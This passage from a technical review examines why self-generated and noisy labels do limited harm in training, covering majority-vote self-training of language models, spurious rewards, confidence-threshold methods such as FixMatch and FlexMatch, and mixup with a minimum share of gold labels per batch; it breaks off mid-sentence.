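| The language model's samples cover its most likely response | Partly. The best sample found gives an upper limit on $1/\pi(y^\star(x)\mid x)$ for each prompt |
| The most likely response is correct | No |

Even with gold labels, the neighbor condition is hard to verify because it concerns every set of errors the student could make. Lang and colleagues approximated it by training classifiers on many samples and taking the lowest value of $k$ they found. This method can miss the worst case.

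The teacher's accuracy is much easier to check. If the teacher mislabels 15 of 100 randomly chosen deer images kept out of training, its true error rate on deer is very unlikely to be as high as a third.

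## Why many wrong self-generated labels do little harm to a language model

Training a language model on its own majority votes can correct its most frequent answer on some problems. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, this way and tested it on the 134 problems at the highest difficulty level in MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. The original model's most frequent answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps, the most frequent answer was right on 13 of those 66. Under the convergence theorem of He and colleagues, all 66 should have stayed wrong, because repeated voting on a problem settles on the answer the model already gives most often.

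Chance explains only part of this improvement. When Wilson and colleagues compared two separate halves of the trained model's answers, 4 of the 55 problems with a wrong majority answer in one half had a right one in the other. Only 3 of the 68 majorities that were right before training became wrong after it. Apart from one exact duplicate and two near duplicates, the training data did not contain these problems, so the model must have learned to solve them by training on others.

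### One update sums over many prompts

The theorem treats each prompt as if the model had separate weights for it. In practice, each training step adds up the gradients from a batch of prompts and updates one shared set of weights. Wilson and colleagues measured how much of the change in a prompt's output comes from that prompt's own gradient. The share was between 0.09% and 0.38% in two Qwen3 models with 64 to 128 prompts per batch, and 0.83% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 64. A prompt's label therefore has very little influence on what the model learns about that prompt.

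In the first training batch, the majority vote was wrong on 76 prompts for which at least one rollout was right. Wilson and colleagues calculated that the majority-vote update would still raise the expected gold reward on 82% of these prompts. Nearly all of this increase came from training on the other prompts in the batch, and it was almost as large as it would have been with gold labels.

Small batches dilute a prompt's own label less. With batches of 16 prompts, the usual size in Shafayat and colleagues' SRT method, a prompt's own share was about 3% in the smaller Qwen3 model and 26% in the Llama model. Several small steps in a row may average out errors much as one large batch does, but only if errors at different steps are unrelated.

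### Shrinkage and misdirection

Whether wrong labels matter then depends on how their effects add up. Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into a part that points along the gold update and a part at right angles to it:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\gamma)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp$$

$\gamma$ is the shrinkage. If it is 0.2, the model moves only 80% as far in the gold direction, much as if the learning rate were lower. The second part, $E_\perp$, changes the direction of the update. Its size relative to $G_{\text{gold}}$ is the misdirection, $R_\perp = \lVert E_\perp\rVert / \lVert G_{\text{gold}}\rVert$.

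To see how large the misdirection gets, take $B$ vectors with typical length $s$ and average pairwise alignment $\rho$. For vectors of equal length, $\rho$ is simply the average cosine between two of them. The squared length of their sum consists of $B$ squared lengths and $B(B-1)$ products between different vectors, so

$$\Bigl\lVert \sum_i v_i \Bigr\rVert^2 = B s^2\bigl(1 + (B-1)\rho\bigr)$$

If the vectors are unrelated, $\rho$ is zero and the length of their sum grows like $\sqrt{B}$, as in a random walk. If they share even a weak common direction, the length eventually grows in proportion to $B$.

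Now suppose a share $w$ of the prompts have wrong labels. Applying the formula once to the $wB$ errors and once to the $B$ gold gradients, and dividing, gives Wilson and colleagues' second proposition:

$$R_\perp^2 = w\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(wB-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

The subscript $e$ refers to the errors and $g$ to the gold gradients. The alignment $\rho_e$, called error coherence, measures how much label errors on different prompts push the shared weights in the same direction.

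Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, the gold gradients have an alignment of 0.02, and errors and gold gradients are equally long. With 256 prompts, the sum of the gold gradients is about 39 times as long as one gradient. If the 77 errors are unrelated, their sum is only about 9 times as long as one gradient, so the misdirection is 0.22.

| Prompts per update | Misdirection if errors are unrelated | Misdirection if errors also have an alignment of 0.02 |
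|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

In a large batch, unrelated errors almost cancel out, even though 30% of the labels are wrong. The misdirection from errors that share a direction never falls below $w(s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$, which is 0.30 here. Without shrinkage, this turns the update by only 17°, so the model can still learn. The greater danger is that the same errors recur at later steps and keep pushing the model in the same direction.

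### Tests on the gradients

To test the argument, Wilson and colleagues computed the gradient of every rollout and then recombined these gradients under different rewards. They could not simply check whether the majority-vote and gold updates were parallel, because even two gold updates from different prompts had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84. They therefore split the prompts into two halves, compared updates across the halves and corrected for the sampling noise:

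$$c_\infty = \frac{\cos(\text{vote},\text{gold})}{\sqrt{\cos(\text{gold},\text{gold})\,\cos(\text{vote},\text{vote})}}$$

This estimates the cosine that the two updates would have with unlimited prompts. It came out between 1.00 and 1.01 on all five models, three from the Qwen family and two from the Llama family. (A true cosine can't exceed 1, but an estimate can.)

They also changed the type of error while keeping the rollouts the same. In one test, they flipped 20% of the gold rewards at random. In another, they flipped the same share by a rule based on length, which rewarded the shortest wrong answers and rejected the longest right ones. The results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base were:

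| Reward | Rewards that differ from gold | Alignment of errors | $c_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.0003 | 1.00 |
| Gold, 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 0.0012 | 1.01 |
| Gold, 20% flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.0428 | 0.29 |
| Separately trained reward model | not comparable | 0.0543 | 0.98 |

Both kinds of label flips produced the same number of errors, but only the flips that followed a shared rule made the update point away from the gold direction. It pointed slightly away when Wilson and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels by length.

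The random flips behave as simple algebra predicts. Flipping a reward $r$ with probability $q$ changes its expected value to $q + (1-2q)r$. Subtracting the average for the prompt removes the constant $q$, which leaves the update from the gold rewards multiplied by $1-2q$. With 20% of rewards flipped, the expected update has the same direction but is 60% as long.

The last row shows that the damage depends on more than alignment. The reward model's errors were more aligned than the length-based flips, yet its update stayed close to the gold direction. Alignment determines whether a deviation from that direction survives in a large batch, but the deviation's size also depends on how large the errors are.

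Another advantage of majority voting is that even when the label is wrong, other wrong answers correctly get no reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, cites a case from test-time training in which, at the start, only 37% of the majority labels were correct but 92% of the rewards were correct.

Wrong labels can do more harm in full training runs than the gradients suggest. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards of 40% of the questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, where the algebra predicts only slower learning. Wrong labels taken from a model's own mistakes lowered average accuracy on five mathematics tests by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.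 These labels resemble wrong majority votes more closely than random flips do, so the harm from wrong votes may be small at moderate error rates, but it isn't zero.

### Training on votes that are nearly all wrong

He et al. tested an extreme case. They sampled 64 rollouts for each problem in DAPO, then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base only on 32 problems for which the model strongly favored an answer that was almost always wrong. One or two votes were right at a few early steps, and none were right after step 100. The model still improved on two sets of competition problems and did not collapse.

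Training on a wrong label may also teach the model something useful. This would explain the result better than correct labels outvoting wrong ones, since there were hardly any correct labels. Wilson and colleagues found that, on prompts where the majority answer was wrong, majority-vote gradients shared a direction about as strongly as the gold gradients for those prompts did. Part of that direction may be learning to end with a readable answer, because both kinds of reward are zero for an unreadable one. In their gold-label run, the share of readable answers rose from 67% to 84% in the first eight steps.

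He and colleagues also used the trajectory-level entropy reward to train the model on one problem at a time, choosing six problems on which the rollout with the highest reward was mostly wrong. In each of the six runs, the model went from wrong to right on two problems it had not trained on. Training on a single problem leaves no other prompts to cancel its errors, so the benefit must have come from a general effect of sharpening. However, the two test problems were favorable choices, because training on them directly with the same reward had already corrected both. The experiment shows that sharpening transfers between problems, but not how often the transfer helps.

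Test-time training gave a similar result. Training the model on the 40 problems of one competition set improved its performance on that set and on another, while training on all of DAPO with the same batch size led to the usual rise and fall in performance.

### Gains from rewards that contain no information

Some of these improvements may have little to do with the labels. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, which started at 49.4%:

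| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Gold labels | 29.1 |
| Majority answers of the original model | 27.1 |
| Only wrong majority answers | 24.1 |
| A coin toss for each rollout | 21.4 |

If a coin toss gives almost three quarters of the gain from gold labels, a similar gain from majority voting doesn't prove that the votes were informative. Llama and OLMo models gained little from the coin toss or the wrong answers, and some got worse.

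Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the Qwen model's existing tendency to write Python code in its solutions, although it couldn't run the code. It did this in 65% of its solutions, and those were right much more often than the others. Spurious rewards raised the share of solutions with code to over 90%. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training.

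"Spurious Rewards" suggests that random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits because of clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, training stops pushing a token up from 0.10 once it reaches 0.12, but a token at 0.90 can't reach its limit of 1.08 because a probability can't exceed 1. Clipping therefore favors what the model already tends to write. Without clipping, random rewards no longer produced reliable gains. For wrong labels, the paper suggests instead that many of the answers are close to the right one, so rewarding them reinforces mostly sound reasoning.

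Memorized test problems are another possible cause of the gains from spurious rewards. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model completed 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model can't have seen, correct rewards improved it steadily but random ones did not. Wu and colleagues conclude that contaminated test data is the main cause. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that spurious rewards make Qwen models retrieve stored answers.

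*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied a model's answers are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) studies versions of OLMo-2 and proposes that random rewards help when the model can already produce useful behavior from the prompt. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping rules.

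This rival explanation weakens Wilson and colleagues' training result more than their gradient results. They trained only a Qwen model, tested it on MATH-500, and did no random-reward run, so some of the 13 corrected majority answers might have appeared with a random reward too. But in their gradient tests, the random reward had no consistent direction, whereas majority voting matched gold labels even in the two Llama models.

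### Why training can still collapse

A run trained on majority-vote labels can match the gold direction at each step and still end with lower accuracy than a run trained on gold labels. After 20 steps, maj@64 on MATH-500 had risen from 0.747 to 0.772 with majority voting and to 0.845 with gold labels. At step 10, doubling the number of prompts per update did not close the gap, so errors within a single batch can't be the only cause.

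Wilson and colleagues therefore compared the errors from nine successive steps. The average cosine between them was 0.03, against 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for gold gradients. Over these steps, the total error grew roughly as the number of steps to the power 0.59, slightly faster than the 0.54 they measured for a random walk of the same kind. This small alignment matters more in longer runs because, by the formula for sums of vectors, a constant cosine of 0.03 starts to dominate the total after about $1/0.03 \approx 33$ steps. The run lasted only 26 steps, while the most stable setting of He and colleagues took about 1,000 to collapse.

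The errors may also become more aligned during training. Once a model gives the same answer to many different problems, its errors push it in the same direction, and adding more prompts to the batch strengthens that push. Wilson and colleagues did not observe this stage. They report that the variety of the model's output rose sharply after step 15 of the majority-vote run, but did not analyze that period.

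They also expect errors to accumulate when a model is trained repeatedly on the same prompts. The results of He and colleagues on small training sets don't contradict this, because training nearly stopped once the votes became unanimous.

Wilson and colleagues also predict that self-training will fail when a model has a misconception that affects many prompts, such as a widely believed falsehood. The wrong answers might differ from question to question but still push the weights in the same direction. This prediction remains untested because their experiments used only mathematics, where most of the errors they measured were specific to one problem.

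## Learning only from confident predictions

Errors that push the shared weights in the same direction don't cancel, no matter how large the batch is. Many methods therefore try to keep wrong labels out of training. The simplest way is to set a confidence threshold, usually written $\tau$.

### Label accuracy against coverage

The table compares two versions of a hypothetical classifier that labels 10,000 pictures and gets 7,710 right. Their labels are identical, but the second version's confidence scores are higher.

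| Confidence | Calibrated: pictures | Calibrated: accuracy | Overconfident: pictures | Overconfident: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4,000 | 60% | 1,000 | 60% |
| 0.80 | 3,000 | 80% | 2,000 | 60% |
| 0.97 | 3,000 | 97% | 7,000 | 84% |

With the calibrated version, a cut-off of 0.95 keeps 3,000 labels, of which 90 (3%) are wrong. A cut-off of 0.75 keeps 6,000, of which 690 (11.5%) are wrong. Without a cut-off, 23% are wrong. Raising $\tau$ therefore makes the labels more accurate but reduces coverage, the share of the unlabeled data that training can use.

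With the overconfident version, the cut-off of 0.95 lets in 1,090 wrong labels, twelve times as many as before, although no label has changed. Mixup, which trains on blends of two pictures, can improve calibration, and a higher cut-off might keep the wrong labels out, since the best labels may still have the highest confidence. But no cut-off helps when the wrong labels have the highest confidence, for example when self-training has led a network to call a whole group of deer "horse" at 0.99.

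Strict cut-offs also favor easy examples. A hard label on a prediction of 0.97 produces a gradient of only 0.03 on the logit, so the model learns very little from the labels that pass. Some classes are also easier than others. If horses and deer are equally common in the data, but 60% of the horses pass and only 10% of the deer, the accepted labels contain six horses for every deer.

### FixMatch and the role of altered pictures

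FixMatch solves the problem of the tiny push by changing the picture between labeling and training. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, describe four steps for each unlabeled picture:

1. Alter it lightly, by mirroring it half the time and shifting it by up to 12.5%.
2. If the model gives some class a probability of at least 0.95 on this copy, take that class as a hard label. Otherwise skip the picture for now.
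3. Distort a second copy heavily with randomly chosen image operations, then blank out a patch of it.
4. Train the model to give the label from step 2 to the distorted copy.

The loss on a batch of $n$ unlabeled pictures is

$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\bigl(\max q_b \ge \tau\bigr)\,\bigl(-\log p_{\hat q_b}(\mathcal{A}(u_b))\bigr)$$

where $q_b$ is the prediction on the lightly altered copy of picture $u_b$, $\hat q_b$ is its top class and $\mathcal{A}(u_b)$ is the distorted copy. If the model gives "deer" 0.97 on the first copy and 0.40 on the second, the push on the logit is 0.60 instead of 0.03.

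The sum is divided by all $n$ pictures, including the skipped ones, so the pseudo-labels have little influence early in training, when few predictions reach 0.95, and more influence as confidence rises. Sohn and colleagues found that this made a slowly rising coefficient like Lee's unnecessary.

They also ran older methods in the same code. With 250 gold labels on CIFAR-10, the average error rates over five choices of gold labels help to separate the cut-off from the distortion:

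| Method | Confidence cut-off | Heavy distortion | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Π-Model (consistency only) | No | No | 54.3% |
| Pseudo-labeling | Yes | No | 49.8% |
| ReMixMatch | No | Yes | 5.4% |
| FixMatch | Yes | Yes | 5.1% |

Distortion seems to account for most of the gain. ReMixMatch's other parts, including mixup and a correction for uneven class predictions, complicate the comparison. FixMatch's advantage over ReMixMatch was larger with 40 gold labels (13.8% error against 19.1%), though the results varied a lot. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, ReMixMatch did better with 400 gold labels, with 44.3% error against 48.9%.

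FixMatch guards against confirmation bias by discarding low-confidence predictions, but it does not filter out confident mistakes. If the model labels a picture of a deer "horse" with 0.97 confidence, that label gets full weight in training, and the model learns to predict "horse" for distorted versions of the picture too. FixMatch also uses the same confidence threshold for every class, which leaves the skew toward easy classes in place.

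### Unstable predictions, negative labels and percentiles

UPS, short for uncertainty-aware pseudo-label selection, dates from 2021 and adds a second test. A label must have high confidence and also low uncertainty, meaning that the prediction hardly changes when, for example, one runs the network several times with random parts switched off. UPS also uses negative labels, which name a class that the picture does not show. *You can't handle the (dirty) truth* (2024) states the rule for a class $k$ with probability $p_k$ and uncertainty $u_k$:

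$$\text{positive if } p_k \ge \tau_p \text{ and } u_k \le \kappa_p, \qquad \text{negative if } p_k \le \tau_n \text{ and } u_k \le \kappa_n$$

A photograph that the model gives a probability of 0.50 for "horse" and 0.45 for "deer" gets no positive label, but it can still get the negative label "not a truck". Negative labels are much easier to get right. With ten classes, even a randomly chosen one is right nine times out of ten. The model also learns less from them, because the usual loss, $-\log(1-p_k)$, has a gradient of only $p_k$ with respect to the class's logit, which is 0.01 for a class with a predicted probability of 0.01.

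*Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation Using Unreliable Pseudo-Labels* (2022) applies a similar idea to individual pixels. A prediction that leaves it unclear whether a pixel belongs to a person or a motorbike can still rule out the other classes, so discarding the pixel wastes information.

The uncertainty test can catch a wrong label that depends on accidental details of the network, but not one that every run of the network repeats. According to *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024), UPS recomputes its labels only after a full round of self-training, so a wrong label that passes both tests stays for the whole round.

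Curriculum Labeling replaces the fixed cut-off with a percentile. It might accept the most confident fifth of the labels in the first round, two fifths in the second, and so on. In the table of 10,000 pictures, accepting the top 30% would select the same 3,000 labels from both versions of the classifier if the overconfident one still ranks them in the same order. A percentile therefore removes the effect of uniform overconfidence, but it accepts just as many labels when most of the predictions are wrong.

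Curriculum Labeling also starts each round with a new, randomly initialized network. This erases the effects of past updates on the weights, much as the periodic resets in *RDumb* did, so errors can carry over only through the labels. The new network may not learn scattered errors, in which case it can correct them in the next round. But if the old network mislabeled a whole group of similar deer, the new one can learn the same mistake from those labels.

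### Cut-offs that follow the model's progress

FlexMatch gives each class its own cut-off. It counts how many unlabeled pictures currently pass 0.95 in each class and lowers the cut-off for classes that lag behind. In the simplest version,

$$\tau_t(c) = 0.95 \cdot \frac{n_t(c)}{\max_{c'} n_t(c')}$$

where $n_t(c)$ is the count for class $c$ at step $t$. If 800 pictures pass as horses and 200 as deer, the cut-off for deer drops to 0.24. This works directly against the skew toward easy classes, and it speeds up training. Wen and colleagues note that FlexMatch gets to about 94% of its full-training accuracy in a fifth of the iterations.

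FlexMatch alters pictures the same way FixMatch does, so comparing the two comes close to isolating the effect of the confidence cut-off. In tests by Gilhuber and colleagues, FlexMatch did better than FixMatch when half of the digits were rare but worse when one style of each digit dominated. A class may have few confident predictions because it is hard, because it is rare, or because the model confuses it with another class. FlexMatch lowers the cut-off in all three cases, so it admits doubtful labels for the classes where the model is weakest.

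FreeMatch also changes the cut-off over time. It starts low and follows a running average of the model's confidence on unlabeled data, with an adjustment for each class. SoftMatch replaces the cut-off with a weight. If $m$ and $s$ are the running mean and standard deviation of the model's confidence, a label with confidence $p$ counts fully when $p \ge m$ and otherwise gets the weight

$$w = e^{-(p-m)^2/(2s^2)}$$

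When confidence has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.10, SoftMatch gives a pseudo-label with confidence 0.70 a weight of 0.61 and one with confidence 0.60 a weight of 0.14. It therefore keeps some of the information that a hard cut-off discards.

Both methods raise their standard as the model grows more confident, so uniform overconfidence does less damage than under a fixed cut-off. But the standard still comes from the model's own confidence, so a wrong label with confidence well above the average passes as easily as before.

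### A second network that scores the labels

All of these rules look only at the prediction. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *SemiReward*, instead train a small second network that looks at both the picture and its proposed label and estimates how good the label is. The target for this estimate is the similarity between the proposed label $y$ and the true label $y^\star$,

$$S(y,y^\star) = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{y\cdot y^\star}{\lVert y\rVert\,\lVert y^\star\rVert} + \frac{1}{2}$$

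The soft label from the first worked example, with 0.67 for "horse", 0.24 for "deer" and 0.09 for "cat", would score 0.97 if the picture showed a horse and 0.67 if it showed a deer.

The scoring network first trains on the gold-labeled pictures alone. A third network, the generator, produces labels for these pictures. Its labels are random at first and gradually improve, so the scoring network trains on labels of every quality. The generator's labels never reach the classifier. In the second stage, the scoring network filters the classifier's pseudo-labels and continues to train on a random tenth of the gold-labeled and accepted pictures.

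Compared with FlexMatch, SemiReward raised the final accuracy of the pseudo-labels from 76.2% to 79.3% on CIFAR-100, from 75.1% to 78.6% on news articles and from 70.3% to 73.7% on city sounds. On the image dataset STL-10 with 40 gold labels, it accepted 90% to 95% of the labels for most of the training, while FlexMatch and FreeMatch stayed below 90%. So better selection can improve label accuracy without accepting fewer labels. Adding SemiReward to FreeMatch also raised classification accuracy by 3.7 points on satellite images with 20 gold labels.

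The first stage gives the scorer information from outside the classifier's own guesses, which no confidence rule has. The second stage makes the scorer less independent because it trains the scorer on accepted pseudo-labels as if they were true, so a wrong label that was accepted can make the scorer accept more like it. The scorer also uses image features from the teacher, so it may miss a difference that the teacher doesn't represent.

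### Filtering weak majorities in language models

When a language model's pseudo-label is the majority vote among its own sampled answers, the winning answer's share of the votes serves as the measure of confidence. The majority-vote reward in *TTRL* (2025) sets no minimum share, so an answer with 4 of 32 votes becomes the label if no other answer has more.

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) show in *What If Consensus Lies?* that GRPO makes answers influential even when they win with few votes. If a share $f$ of the rollouts gives the winning answer and gets the reward, each of them has a score of $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$, which is 3 when $f = 0.1$ and 0.33 when $f = 0.9$. Multiplying this score by $f$ gives the total push toward the winner, which is 0.3 in both cases, so a winner with 10% of the votes has as much influence as one with 90%.

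Their method, SCRL, accepts a winner only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. In the earlier worked example, a wrong answer with 40% of the votes beat a correct one with 30%. SCRL would reject that winner because its lead is too small, but it would accept the same wrong answer if it had 45% of the votes.

SCRL also gives negative labels to answers with less than 12.5% of the votes if the model was at least as uncertain as usual while writing them, measured by average token entropy. It doesn't penalize rare answers that the model wrote confidently, because they may be right. On MATH-500, wrong rollouts had an average entropy of 0.272 and correct ones 0.245, so entropy separates the two only weakly.

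Rejecting the winning answer doesn't entirely stop the model from reinforcing its own preferences. A small term in SCRL's reward favors low-entropy answers, which is a kind of confidence reward, and it applies even when no answer wins. Because GRPO rescales the rewards within each prompt, this term can produce full-size scores when nothing else distinguishes the rollouts.

With 32 rollouts per problem, SCRL raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on five tests from 33.1% under plain voting to 34.7%. With 64 rollouts the gain was only 0.7 points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved far more, from 41.6% to 49.3%, but largely because plain voting broke down on one test, Minerva. On the other four tests the average gain was 2.8 points.

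Yan and colleagues also removed one component at a time with Qwen2.5-3B:

| Version | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Full SCRL | 8.4% | 41.5% |
| No cut-off for winners | 3.9% | 41.8% |
| No negative labels | 1.2% | 37.7% |
| Negative labels without the entropy test | 3.6% | 39.3% |

On the harder competition, AIME 2025, the cut-off helped only when combined with negative labels. Without them, the trained model did no better than the original, which scored 1.9%. The test has 30 problems, so these differences amount to about two problems or fewer. On AMC, the cut-off made almost no difference.

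The cut-off can also be too strict. On Minerva's physics problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 29.5% with SCRL and 31.6% with plain voting. Yan and colleagues explain that the small model's answers were scattered, and that correct answers split the vote when they were written in different forms or rounded differently, so too often no answer met SCRL's cut-off.

### Weighted votes and several labels per problem

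Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, keep every problem but change how its votes count. Their method, SCOPE, weights each rollout's vote by the model's confidence while writing it. For each token, it takes the $k$ most likely candidates and computes

$$C = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P(j)$$

This number is high when one candidate has nearly all the probability, because the others are then very unlikely. With $k=2$, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give 2.3, while 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.8. SCOPE averages $C$ within each reasoning step and then over the steps, so a long, easy passage is less likely to outweigh a doubtful step. An answer with two votes beats one with three if its rollouts are more than 1.5 times as confident.

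SCOPE then splits the rollouts into subgroups and gives each its own label. For each label, it draws a random sample from all the rollouts, with repeats allowed, and takes a weighted vote. Every subgroup gets the same label when one answer has a large lead, but the labels differ when the vote is close. In the example with 40% and 30%, the correct answer would win the vote in about one sample in six if each sample had 64 equally weighted votes, so some correct rollouts would still earn a reward.

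Subgroup size changes during training to balance how often rollouts agree with their subgroup's label against how many different labels there are. Wang and colleagues call the first measure reasoning quality, but a model whose rollouts agree on wrong answers scores just as well on it.

SCOPE raised average accuracy over plain voting by 1.8 to 4.4 points on all four models tested. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the share of correct pseudo-labels rose from 25.4% to 30.7%. Confidence weighting with one label for all rollouts already reached 29.6%, but a version without subgroups scored only 16.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 16.5% for plain voting and 22.5% for full SCOPE. More accurate labels were therefore not enough, and allowing competing answers mattered at least as much.

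About 70% of the labels were still wrong, and the same model produces both the votes and their weights. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that rewards become more vulnerable to miscalibration and correlated errors as they depend less on independent evidence. If the model confidently generates a wrong solution that already leads the vote, SCOPE increases that lead.

### When the correct answer disappears from the vote

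A filter applied to each vote separately doesn't account for how the votes change during training. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems through majority-vote training. On the MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ended up getting wrong or solving less often, the correct answer won about 58% of the early votes but almost none in the last third of training. They call the period in which the correct answer can still win the extinction window.

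Their warning sign is the flip rate, the share of recent steps at which a problem's winning answer changed. It needs no gold labels. It typically rises while answers compete and falls once one of them dominates, before the model's test accuracy visibly drops. TTRL-Guard uses it in three ways:

- While the winner keeps changing, it reduces the weight of the problem's reward, which slows the race.
- During the same period, it gives a small reward to any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes. The correct answer with 30% would qualify, but one with 20% would not.
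- Once a formerly contested problem has a stable winner, it skips some of the updates on that problem.

Lin and colleagues compared the methods on four mathematics tests. The average accuracies were:

| Model | Original | Majority voting | SCOPE | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.3% | 24.1% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.3% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3% | 57.6% | 59.5% | 59.7% |

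TTRL-Guard improved on plain voting with all three models, while SCOPE did not help Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The paper's headline gain of 54% is that model's relative improvement on AIME 2025, from 15.6% to 24.1%, or between two and three more problems out of 30.

The evidence about individual problems is harder to accept. With plain voting, Lin and colleagues classify 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems as degraded for the Llama model, and report an average drop of 63 points on those problems. That alone would lower average accuracy by about 34 points, and the only category that improved contained 0.2% of the problems. Yet they report that the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. These figures are inconsistent unless the answers sampled in training differ greatly from those in the test. Wilson and colleagues also found the opposite pattern in Qwen3-4B-Base, where training corrected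 more majority answers than it made wrong.

TTRL-Guard cannot tell whether a stable winning answer is correct, so it skips updates on problems that settled on the correct answer as well as those that settled on a wrong one. Lin and colleagues say that it works best when the original model solves roughly 30% to 70% of the problems, and that settings tuned on one dataset may do harm on another. When the model initially solves almost none of the problems, there is usually no correct minority answer to protect.

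## Mixup, true labels and exploration as limits on certainty

Confidence filters discard low-confidence pseudo-labels, but training can still give the model high confidence in any wrong labels that pass. Arazo and colleagues instead trained on every pseudo-label and changed the training so that the network could not easily reach high confidence in any of them.

### The basic method

They started from a method for cleaning up mislabeled datasets. The network first trains for ten epochs on gold labels alone and then gives every unlabeled picture a soft pseudo-label. During each later epoch, the program stores the network's softmax output for each picture, and at the end of the epoch these outputs replace the old pseudo-labels. The loss is

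$$\ell = \ell^* + 0.8\,R_A + 0.4\,R_H$$

where $\ell^*$ is the cross-entropy on all labels, gold and pseudo. $R_A$ is the penalty for uneven class predictions described earlier, and $R_H$ is the average entropy of the predictions, which pushes the network toward confident answers.

The two penalties have to be balanced. With the two changes described below, mixup and a minimum number of gold labels per batch, Arazo and colleagues got an error of 13.7% on CIFAR-10 using 500 gold labels. When they raised the weight of $R_H$ to 2 and lowered that of $R_A$ to 0.1, the error rose to 84.0%, close to the 90% error of a network that puts every picture in the same class.

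Without those two changes, the basic method had an error of 52.4% with only 500 gold labels. A network trained on 500 gold labels alone, with stronger augmentation, misclassified 43.6% of the test pictures, so the pseudo-labels may well have done more harm than good.

### Mixup

Mixup trains a network on blends of two pictures, $x_p$ and $x_q$, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$x = \delta x_p + (1-\delta)x_q, \qquad y = \delta y_p + (1-\delta)y_q$$

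The program draws $\delta$ at random for each blend. Arazo and colleagues mostly used a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

Suppose the network confidently labels a photograph of a deer as a horse, and mixup blends it with a picture of a frog at $\delta = 0.6$, giving a target of 0.6 for "horse" and 0.4 for "frog". Since the gradient on a logit is the prediction minus the label, training on the blend raises the probability of "horse" if it is below 0.6 and lowers it if it is above, whereas a hard label would keep raising it toward 1. With a uniform $\delta$, the larger of the two shares averages 0.75, so blends of different classes seldom have a near-certain target. To fit these targets, the network has to change its prediction gradually between one picture and the other, which also lowers its confidence on ordinary pictures and improves its calibration.

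Mixup keeps the wrong class's lead small, which makes it easier for other pictures to reverse. It does not correct the wrong label, because "horse" still has the larger share of the target. The pseudo-labels have to come from unblended pictures, so the network makes a second pass over the originals to produce them.

### A minimum number of gold labels in every batch

Lower confidence alone does not stop pseudo-labels from outvoting gold ones. Arazo and colleagues show this by splitting the cross-entropy into two parts:

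$$\ell^* = N_l\,\bar\ell_l + N_u\,\bar\ell_u$$

$N_l$ and $N_u$ are the numbers of gold-labeled and unlabeled pictures, and $\bar\ell_l$ and $\bar\ell_u$ are their average losses. These experiments used 45,000 pictures for training and 5,000 for validation. With 500 gold labels, the other 44,500 training pictures are unlabeled, so the unlabeled term has 89 times the weight of the labeled one. Requiring at least $k = 16$ gold labels in every batch of 100 reduces the ratio to about five to one.

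The validation errors on CIFAR-10 show the effect of each change:

| Version | 500 gold labels | 4,000 gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 52.44% | 11.40% |
| With $k = 16$ | 35.08% | 10.90% |
| With mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% |
| With mixup and $k = 16$ | 13.68% | 6.90% |

With 500 gold labels, mixup and a minimum number of gold labels per batch each reduced error by 17 to 20 points alone, and by 39 points together. Their effects barely overlap, which makes sense if mixup limits confidence while the extra gold labels push predictions toward the correct classes. With 4,000 gold labels, a batch already contains about nine, and setting a minimum helps little.

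Increasing $k$ to 64 raised the error with 500 gold labels and mixup to 19.4%. At that setting, the network trains on each gold-labeled picture about 160 times per pass through the unlabeled pictures, compared with 17 times at $k = 16$, so it may memorize them.

To check that these changes reduced confirmation bias, Arazo and colleagues measured how certain the network was when it was wrong. At epoch $t$, they took the $M_t$ misclassified pictures and computed

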